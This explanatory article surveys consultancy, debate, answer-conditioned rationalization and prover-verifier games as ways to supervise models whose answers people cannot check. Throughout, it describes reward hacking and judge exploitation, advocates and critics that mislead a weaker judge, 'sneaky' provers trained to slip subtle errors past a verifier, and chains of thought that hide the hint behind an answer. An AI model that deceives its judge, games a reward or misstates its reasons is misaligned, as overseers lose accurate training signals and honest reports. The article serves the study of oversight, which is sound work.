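# Consultancy and debate: asking an AI model to argue for a given answer, and whether its arguments make a reliable training signal

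## The roles, the judge and the training signal

Consultancy and debate are procedures for reaching a verdict on a question that the judge, a person or a system, cannot settle alone. In consultancy, one large language model (LLM) argues for one answer before the judge. In debate, two LLMs argue against each other and the judge picks a winner. AI safety researchers study both because a verdict can become a training signal, meaning the label, preference or reward that a learning algorithm uses to determine which outputs to make more likely.

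Such procedures are needed because people cannot check the answers to some tasks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed debate as a training method, sorts tasks by what a human overseer can do with them. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image, and a machine can learn these by imitation. They cannot perform others but can recognize success, and the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, a person may be unable to tell whether an answer is right even after hearing it explained, because the flaw is too subtle. A learning algorithm needs a training signal on those tasks too, so somebody has to reward answers they cannot check. The problem of accurately supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisor is called scalable oversight.

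Experiments on this problem need a judge, at least one advocate, and a source of ground truth. The judge is the person or weaker model that reads the arguments and gives a verdict. An advocate is any model that argues for an answer, alone or against an opponent. The phrase "LLM as a debater" describes a language model in this role. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know independently of the judge, usually from an answer key.

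Experimenters deliberately give the advocate an advantage over the judge. They may let only the advocate read a text, or they may choose a less capable model as the judge. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and used the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. They had the answer to every problem but used the answers only for measurement. Anyone with an answer key could simply train on it, and the mathematics stands in for work that has none, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research.

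### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the score normally applies to a whole response rather than to each word. What the model learns depends heavily on where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard recipe. A model first learns to follow instructions from examples. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Finally the algorithm shifts the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual link between scores and choices,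 as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out in a survey for statisticians, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Training then maximises the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the pairs. When the two responses are explanations, the one that the label marks as better is the preferred explanation.

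Liu and colleagues illustrate a preference pair with a question about who is president of South Africa. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and politely advises checking recent sources, and the rater preferred it. A rater who didn't know the answer would still have had to choose, and might have chosen the second response for its politeness.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, credit the method to earlier work by Bai and colleagues, whose Constitutional AI had a model revise its own responses using written principles and then had an AI evaluator choose between pairs of responses. Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct version, in which a language model gives the reward during training, without a separate reward model. One motive for RLAIF is cost. Another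 is the length of the work to be rated. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper of the same title, point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person can read quickly enough to be useful. The 2026 Gemini experiments used the direct version. The researchers put each solution to the judge eight times and averaged the votes, so six approvals out of eight gave a reward of 0.75.

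Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no judge of either kind. The method, named in *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), keeps the RLHF training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A program compares the final answer with the key, or runs the code against its tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. This signal is much cleaner than a preference, but it can be sparse when the model rarely succeeds. RLVR also works only where a program can check the answer, and a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets the full reward. In experiments on judges, RLVR gives an approximate upper limit on the results to expect if the judge were always right about the final answer.

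No judge is always right, and training makes a judge's mistakes matter more than their frequency suggests. Liu and colleagues explain this by treating the reward as the true worth of a response plus an error. An algorithm that searches for high rewards cannot distinguish responses of real worth from responses with a large, favourable error, so it finds both. Training therefore changes the mix of responses that reach the judge, and a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on those a trained model produces. Winning approval through the judge's errors and biases is called judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking.

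### One question, three arrangements

Suppose the question is what year a weaving mill closed for good, and the source is a ninety-page history of the company. The candidate answers are 1931 and 1934. An early chapter records that the looms stopped in March 1931. Page sixty, in a chapter about something else, mentions that a smaller crew restarted them the next year and that the last weavers left in 1934. The ground truth is therefore 1934. The advocates have read the whole book, but the judge has not and has only a few minutes.

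In the simplest arrangement, the advocate explains a known answer. The experimenter might tell it that the answer is 1934 and ask it to argue for that. Because the ground truth fixes the advocate's position, the advocate can't be rewarded for choosing the right answer, but its explanation can still be used for training. The explanation can serve as a text to imitate or as the preferred one in a pair, or it can earn a reward when the judge reads it and reaches the right conclusion. Kenton and colleagues used a variant of this last scheme. They kept a set of solutions fixed and rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict on each, whether by defending the solution or by criticizing it.

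In consultancy, a coin toss decides whether the advocate, called the consultant, argues for 1931 or 1934. The judge knows both candidate answers and can ask questions before deciding. A consultant assigned the wrong year can quote the genuine sentence about March 1931 and not mention page sixty. Its success depends on how far it persuades the judge of its assigned answer, so it gains as much by winning the judge over to 1931 as to 1934. Ground truth is used only after the verdict, to score the judge.

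The name "consultancy" comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used it as a baseline for debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, they reasoned, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful, and a consultant told to argue for the wrong answer half the time makes that danger explicit. The even split also keeps the judge from defaulting to the consultant's answer, which makes the results comparable with those of a debate between one right and one wrong answer. The split is a harsh assumption, because a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself have given.

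Debate adds an opponent. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, both agents see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. In the mill example, the advocate for 1931 produces its quotation and the advocate for 1934 replies with the passage on page sixty. The judge still has not read the book, but now has to weigh a passage that a lone consultant for 1931 would have left out. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they present as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

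Michael and colleagues, whose debaters included people as well as GPT-4, turned this into a scoring rule. A debater's score was the base-two logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge of the mill debate ends at 80% for 1934, the advocate for 1934 scores −0.32 and the advocate for 1931 scores −2.32. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each further round the judge requested. Only the judge's score therefore depends directly on which answer is correct.

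Debate also has a lopsided form, with a proposer and a critic, which Kenton and colleagues used for training in 2026. The proposer writes its own solution to an open question. The critic sees the question and the solution, but not the proposer's private reasoning, and writes an attack. The proposer's reward is its share of the judge's votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. If the proposer wins six votes out of eight, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, before penalties for faulty formatting or excess length. The reward doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct, so a critic that talks the judge out of a correct answer receives the same reward as one that exposes a wrong one.

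| Arrangement | Who picks the answer | What earns the advocate its reward | Where ground truth enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a known answer | The experimenter, from the key | A good explanation, or a judge who reaches the truth | Before the argument |
| Consultancy | A coin toss | The judge accepts the assigned answer | Afterwards, to mark the judge |
| Open consultancy | The advocate | The judge accepts the chosen answer | Afterwards, to mark judge and advocate |
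| Debate with fixed sides | The experimenter, one side each | The judge sides with it against the opponent | In setting up the sides, then to mark the judge |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer | Votes for the proposer; votes against for the critic | Afterwards, to mark judge and proposer |

### Helping a judge and training an advocate

Arguments can help a judge answer a question at inference time, when a trained model is being used and its parameters don't change. For example, a reader with only a few minutes might want to know when a mill closed. Two models argue over the date, and the reader comes away with a better answer than a guess.

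The other use is to train the advocate on the judge's verdicts over many questions. The arguments then serve the training and can be dropped afterwards. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the agents can stop after stating their answers, without debating. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first response at deployment and discard the critic's output. They accept that the critic may lie during training, provided that the pressure makes the proposer's first answer correct. Those lies would matter more to a reader who wanted guidance from the debate itself.

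These uses need separate measurements. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match ground truth, and it measures how well the arguments help a judge decide. Proposer accuracy is the share of the trained model's own answers that are correct, and it measures what the training has taught. Proposer accuracy can't be measured when the experimenter assigns the sides, because a consultant assigned to argue for 1931 by a coin toss hasn't shown which year it would have chosen.

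Judge accuracy can fall while proposer accuracy rises, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model answers a hundred questions like the one about the mill. Before training, it proposes the correct year on 50 of them, and the judge's verdict is right on 80. After training, it proposes the correct year on 75, but it has also become so persuasive that the judge accepts every proposal. The model's answers are better, with proposer accuracy up from 50% to 75%, even though judge accuracy has fallen from 80% to 75%. But the judge's verdicts no longer work as a training signal, because they reward right and wrong answers alike, and further training can push the model in any direction that pleases the judge.

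Plain accuracy hides that collapse, because a judge that accepts every answer still scores 75% if the model is right 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the judge in their 2026 training runs with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the counts of right and wrong answers the judge accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0, however often the model is correct. The researchers treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking and reported proposer accuracy beside it.

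Most experiments still measure judge accuracy with advocates that have not been trained to argue, largely because such tests take far less compute than training runs. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues said they were using judge accuracy at inference time as a proxy for a protocol's value as a training signal. They noted that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's signal has converged. They also worried that their advocates may have been poor at defending wrong answers because earlier RLHF had encouraged honesty, among other qualities.

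## Explaining an answer already known to be correct

The simplest way to train a model on arguments needs no judge. Someone with an answer key gives the model a question and its correct answer, asks for an argument that reaches the answer, discards the attempts that fail a check, and trains the model on the rest. This is useful because answer keys are common, while written-out reasoning is scarce and expensive. The method also provides a training signal on questions the model never gets right, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides none, because a model can often explain an answer it could not have found.

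For the mill, the prompt would contain the question, the company history and the year 1934. The model writes its explanation, and a program checks that the text ends in the right year. The experimenter then stores the question and the explanation as a training example, without the line that stated the year, because the trained model will have to reason without it.

### Rationalization in STaR and after

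*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds a training loop around this idea and calls the explaining step rationalization. The loop starts with GPT-J (a language model with 6 billion parameters), a handful of worked examples, and thousands of questions with answers but no reasoning. In each round the model writes a rationale (its reasoning in words) and an answer for every question, and a program keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. In one sample prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the second answer is correct, the program saves the rationale without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. The researchers then train the original GPT-J on all the saved rationales, and the resulting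 model starts the next round. Without rationalization, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because the questions it fails supply no training data.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J trained to answer directly scored 60.0%. The loop without rationalization reached 68.8% and the full loop 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalization added little: accuracy was 10.7% with it and 10.1% without. Rationalized examples made up only 0.5% of that training set, so they had little chance to affect the result.

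Later papers also have a model explain a known answer, but they change the procedure around that step. *SkillFactory* (2025) uses hints on questions that are too hard for the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its prompt tells the model never to mention the hint, and a filter drops any response containing the word "hint". *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which uses questions about images, adds "negative rationalization", in which the model is given the correct answer and explains why each other option is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model is given the solution and rewarded according to how well a student model understands its explanation. This is similar to prover-verifier games, which reward explanations that a weaker checker can follow.

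By 2026 much of the work had moved to on-policy self-distillation. As *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines it, the model writes an attempt from the question alone, and a copy of the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution, acts as the teacher. At every token of the attempt, training moves the model's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. The answer can still do harm, even though the model never copies a whole text written with the answer in view. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), teachers given only the final answer lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points with short attempts and by 5.0 with longer ones. Teachers given the solution to an unrelated problem did better than those given only the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, also rates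 the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to put in the teacher's prompt.

*PAST* (2026) contains a toy proof that a perfect teacher of this kind can teach nothing. A response is a string of T bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are equal. The student flips a fair coin for each bit, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or once in 512 tries for ten bits. The teacher is given the student's finished string, and at every position it recommends the value of the last bit. When the teacher writes its own string by this rule, it always succeeds. But when the student chooses its third bit, it hasn't generated the last one yet. Over many attempts the recommendation is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which matches the student's existing behavior, so training changes nothing.

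### The preference form and the DPO loss

So far the model has learned only from explanations that end correctly. An experimenter can also use the bad ones by pairing them with good ones: the explanation of the correct answer becomes the preferred explanation, and the explanation of a wrong answer the dispreferred one. The standard algorithm for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training lowers) is

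L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred ("winning") text and y_l is the dispreferred ("losing") one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to the whole text y after the prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a text has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the same curve that links scores to choices in RLHF, and the logarithms are natural. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

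Let x be the question about the mill together with the source, y_w an explanation that ends in 1934, and y_l one that ends in 1931. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose some training makes the 1934 explanation e² times as likely as before (about seven times) and the 1931 explanation e^−3 times as likely (about a twentieth). With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss falls to 0.47. Leaving out the constant β, the pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.50 to 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.38, while pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight.

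This loss depends only on how much the probability of one text has changed relative to the other's. If the 1934 explanation had become e^−2 times as likely and the 1931 explanation e^−7 times, the loss would again be 0.47, although the model would now be less likely to produce the good explanation than before training. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, observed this on GSM8K, where plain DPO lowered the probability of the preferred solutions. They added a term that rewards the model for making the preferred text likely. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 55.6% of the test problems before training. After one round, it solved 73.1% with the extra term and 61.8% without it. Training on the correct solutions alone, as in the first round of STaR, gave 65.2%. That training also raised the probability of the incorrect solutions, which may be why adding the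 pairs helped. Four rounds with the extra term brought accuracy to 81.6%.

### What a pair can teach

Preference pairs differ in what separates the preferred response from the dispreferred one. Pang and colleagues sampled thirty solutions to each problem without giving the model the answer, then sorted them using the answer key. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompted the model with the correct answer to get the preferred explanation and without it to get the dispreferred one. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which trains a model to say which of two responses is better, prompts the model once with the correct verdict and once with the incorrect one, and pairs the two arguments. In *ExPO*, only the preferred explanations are written with the answer in the prompt, so a model trained on them might learn to write as if it had been given the answer. Prompting with a verdict for both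 arguments avoids this problem.

When the two explanations defend different answers, the label shows only that the text ending in 1934 beat the text ending in 1931. The loss adjusts the probability of each text as a whole, without separating the reasons from the conclusion, so a model can lower it by making "1934" more likely at the end while reading the source as carelessly as before. An explanation that reached 1934 by a bad argument, such as that most mills in the district closed that year, would win its pair just as one that quoted page sixty would. The argument for the method is that training uses thousands of questions with different answers, so sound reasoning ought to be the most useful thing the winning explanations share.

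Zhou and colleagues tried using expert-written solutions as the preferred texts and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. The loss dropped close to zero while accuracy lagged. They attribute this to the expert texts being so improbable for the model that a tiny rise in their probability was enough to put them ahead. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on these pairs got at least one of four attempts right on 43.7% of problems, against 54.3% when the model's own explanations were the preferred texts. When training was repeated with new explanations in each round, the figures were 49.3% and 60.4% respectively. Llama 3.2 was an exception in the repeated version, where the expert solutions did better on MATH, 53.6% to 50.2%.

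If both explanations defend 1934, they get the same mark under the answer key, so it cannot be used to rank them. Pipelines that depend on the key have to work around such questions. Pang and colleagues drop a problem when the model produces no wrong solutions, and on GSM8K they add the human-written solution when the model produces no right ones. *J4R* (2025), which trains models as judges, samples twenty judgments for each case. When all twenty agree, there are no reasoned judgments with opposing verdicts to pair, so the method trains the model on the verdict alone.

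Ranking two explanations of the same answer requires something other than the answer key, usually a judge. Zelikman and colleagues had twenty crowdworkers rank rationales that all defended the correct option. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR-trained model's rationales above the untrained model's. They were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to human-written ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the human-written set was poor. Zhou and colleagues propose using the model being trained as the judge, preferring whichever explanation makes it more likely to give the correct answer. This rule has a loophole, because an explanation that states the answer in its first line will score very well.

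### Why a correct conclusion does not certify the reasons

Checking an explanation against an answer key tests only its final answer, not its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues list rationales from their CommonsenseQA runs that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. One question describes a squirrel running home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded "tree". When a question has five options, a fifth of explanations with randomly guessed answers would pass the check, and the researchers warn that two-option questions yield many poor rationales. They also tried replacing rationalization with more sampling at higher randomness. This produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

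Rationalization has a further fault because the conclusion comes before the reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which a model settles on its answer before writing its chain of thought, the reasoning that is supposed to lead to that answer. An argument written this way can be sound, just as a proof can be valid when its author already believed the theorem. But writing it did not require searching for the answer, so a model that learns from it may not learn to search.

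In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far an answer in the prompt steers the reasoning. They took user queries with a strong model's responses, which stood in for the known answers, and had a smaller model write reasoning that led to each response. The first measure was how many of the response's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. The second was how much more certain the model became about each next token when the response was in its prompt. The third was how much easier the response became to predict from the reasoning. They calibrated the measures with reasoning written without the response at one extreme and the response itself at the other. On the second and third measures, only 38.0% of the explanations written with the response in the prompt fell in the region typical of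 reasoning written without it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end did not help. On the researchers' scale, overlap in wording fell from 41.9 to 40.2, while the steering of individual tokens rose from 47.5 to 52.5. These shifts are modest, but they count against the instruction in *SkillFactory* to reason as though no hint existed. Having the model first outline abstract steps, such as "plan" and "infer", and then fill in the content worked better, raising the share in the unaided region to 54.8%. Peng and colleagues' third measure is also close to the quantity that Zhou and colleagues use to pick winners. Zhou and colleagues prefer an explanation from which the answer is easy to predict, while Peng and colleagues take a very high score as a sign that the text is simply carrying the answer.

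A model's stated reasons can also differ from the ones that produced its answer. To test this, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it, or they cut the chain short or insert mistakes to see how much the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was given 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct answer in the prompt is the most helpful hint possible, so explanations written from one probably seldom disclose their source, and a filter that discards explanations containing the word "hint" removes those that do. However, *Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it tested only one type of hint,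 designed to elicit sycophancy.

A model can also learn to depend on the hint if it stays in the prompt during training. When Zelikman and colleagues included some hinted examples in their training data, the model wrote that airports are places where people wait for flights and then chose "train station", the marked option. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that always had the full correct reasoning in its training prompts scored 95.2% on a mathematics test when the test prompts contained it too. The same model scored 20.4% with misleading reasoning in the prompt and 33.6% with no reasoning there, compared with 38.4% without reasoning for a model whose training limited the help.

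### Whether training on such explanations raises accuracy

The main defence of the method is that it works despite these faults, and Zhou and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. If displaying the answer is equivalent to conditioning on it in the sense of probability theory, each explanation becomes more common in proportion to the probability that the model answers correctly after it. Suppose that two explanations are equally common at first and lead to the right answer 90% and 10% of the time, an average of 50%. With the answer displayed, they would appear in a ratio of nine to one, and the average would rise to 82%. A prompt may not have exactly this effect, but the gains on hard problems were large. Zhou and colleagues added explanations generated this way to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's sampled answers with one another and gets no useful signal when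 all of them are wrong. On the hardest level of MATH, the model then solved 23% of problems in at least one of four attempts, against 2% with GRPO alone and 12% with GRPO and expert solutions.

A more controlled test gave the opposite result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once when given the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only correct solutions and trained one copy of the model on each set. On 500 test problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on solutions written from the answer scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Training on solutions written from the answer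 also lowered scores on code, even though every training example had passed its tests. It did not do so on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model selects an option and does not have to derive it. This fits STaR's gain on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice.

Peng and colleagues also saw a steep drop, with Qwen3-8B falling from 70.0% to 33.3% on a competition mathematics test after training on reasoning written backwards from responses. However, the training queries contained little competition mathematics, and there was no matching run trained on unaided reasoning for this test, so the drop can't be attributed to the visible answer alone.

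Part of the disagreement comes from how accurate the model was before training. Qwen3-8B was already near the ceiling, so training on the answer-led solutions could only damage it. A weaker model in the same study, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 79.6% to 82.4% on such solutions, but it reached 89.7% on unaided ones. If the trained model were compared only with the untrained one, the rise to 82.4% would look like a success. Zhou and colleagues found most of their gain on problems that the model almost never solves, where unaided solutions are scarce. Even so, when Lee and colleagues used hints only for the problems the model had failed, as STaR does, accuracy was 4.0 points lower than with unaided solutions only. Gains in accuracy can also hide other harms. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

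In the 2026 experiment, filtering recovered some of the loss. Of the answer-led solutions, 47.4% stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, against 26.6% of the unaided ones. A model trained only on those early-stating solutions scored 64.2%, and one trained only on the others scored 86.2%. Deleting the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised the first model's score to 88.8%. Changing the request worked better still: with the answer still in the prompt, telling the model to derive first and state the answer afterwards cut the penalty from 16.2 points to 4.3, and the mildest instruction cut it to 0.7. Most of the damage therefore came from asking the model to argue towards the answer, as an advocate is asked to do.

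The other fix is to check each step. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare explanations by their number of correct steps, and it favoured those written with the answer in the prompt. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) builds its pairs from individual reasoning steps, using a tree search over possible lines of reasoning to select the preferred ones. An answer key that lists only final answers doesn't show whether a step is right, so checking steps needs a judge, whose errors then enter the training signal. In the mill example, the judge would have to read page sixty, or trust the explanation's account of it, to decide whether the page describes the last weavers leaving. Experimenters who have the answer key can at least reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as Kenton and colleagues did.

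## Training explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Prover-verifier games use an answer key to train a model to write explanations that are both correct and easy to check. This model, the prover, writes a solution, and a weaker model, the verifier, scores how convincing it is. The answer key is used to train the verifier and to determine whether a convincing solution earns the prover a reward or a penalty. A correct solution that the verifier can't follow therefore earns little reward.

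### Which side commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. In the paper's yes-or-no questions, the prover always argues for "yes", whatever the truth, while the verifier tries to answer correctly, so the two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can ever convince it of a false one.

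The verifier reads the prover's message and assigns a probability to each answer. The verifier's loss is −log p(true answer), and the prover's loss is −log p(yes).

Whether these losses produce a good verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose that half the questions have the answer yes and that the prover commits first. If its messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If its messages let the verifier give yes a probability of 90% on the true cases and 10% on the false ones, the prover's average loss is (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or 1.20. The prover therefore does better by telling the verifier nothing, an outcome that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, it can accept only evidence it is able to check, and the prover's best reply is to supply such evidence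 wherever it exists. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones, as long as the verifier commits before it sees the particular question. A verifier that has already seen the question can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover.

They tested the idea on images of 100 red and blue squares, each containing a small plus sign whose colour the verifier had to report. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true case and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A second verifier, trained with a prover that was always on the side of the truth, rejected none of the false ones under the same attacks. (The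 paper calls this measure both precision and specificity, but only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true case.)

These are toy problems with tiny networks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also calls the theory's match between the equilibria and valid proof systems "severely limited", because it requires a verifier that is never fooled. Work on language models has only produced verifiers that are fooled less often.

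### One round with a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI played the game with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main runs had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers used the GSM8K word problems and added 100,000 synthetic ones. They trained the prover on half the problems and the verifier on the other half.

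A round begins with the verifier. The researchers sample solutions from the prover, balance them so that half are correct according to the key, and train the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores. For a correct solution c and an incorrect one w, training raises

log σ( V(c) − V(w) ),

where V is the verifier's score and σ is the curve that links scores to choices in RLHF. A small penalty keeps the scores near zero.

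The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. It is a single model with two prompts. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed solution, and the sneaky one asks for a solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average, and the reward R is:

- helpful role, V′ above 0: R = V′ if the solution is correct, −V′ if it is incorrect
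- sneaky role, V′ above 0: R = −V′ if the solution is correct, V′ if it is incorrect
- either role, V′ at or below 0: R = −1

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives two sneaky solutions. One multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The other calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 and gets 75 for her father's. The scores below are invented and average 0.5, and the last two columns show the reward a solution would earn in each role.

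| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with every step set out | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 45, with steps that are hard to follow | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 75, from the wrong age for Shawna | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 36, from the bad multiplication | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Training in the helpful role favours the clear, correct solution, while training in the sneaky role favours 75, because the verifier is more likely to accept a misread relationship than a wrong product. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, marked right or wrong using the answer key, and start again with both models reset to their original weights. Only the solutions carry over. Because the next verifier is trained on solutions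 with the error that produced 75, the sneaky prover has to find a different one.

In the helpful column, the correct but obscure solution gets a lower reward than the wrong but plausible one. This breaks the theory's condition that any solution that fits its role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that meets the condition, which gave the verifier's score to a solution that fits its role and −2 to any other, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier sort solutions by style without checking the mathematics. With this reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training, while with the first reward it was close to guessing by the last round.

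### What human readers could check

The baseline was a prover trained on the answer key alone, as in RLVR. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

To measure the loss, the researchers showed 75 contractors one solution at a time and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether it was valid, without calculators or scratch paper. Half the solutions were correct, and the contractors got no feedback on their judgments. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Accuracy and speed both fell on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized solutions. The drop was largest on problems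 that the model could not reliably solve, where a check matters most.

The helpful prover did not have this problem. By the final round, it solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and contractors judged the two models' solutions equally accurately. But it gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained on correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers at OpenAI call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and that of the prover trained on correctness alone at about 80%.

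It is encouraging that training against a small model helped people, since nobody had trained the prover on human judgments of clarity. It is less certain how far the result extends. The experiment covers one set of easy, fairly uniform problems, and "legible" here means that a hurried reader can tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because those produced only correct or only incorrect solutions. The accuracy lost to legibility training may be smaller than it looks, since the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable. They knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point.

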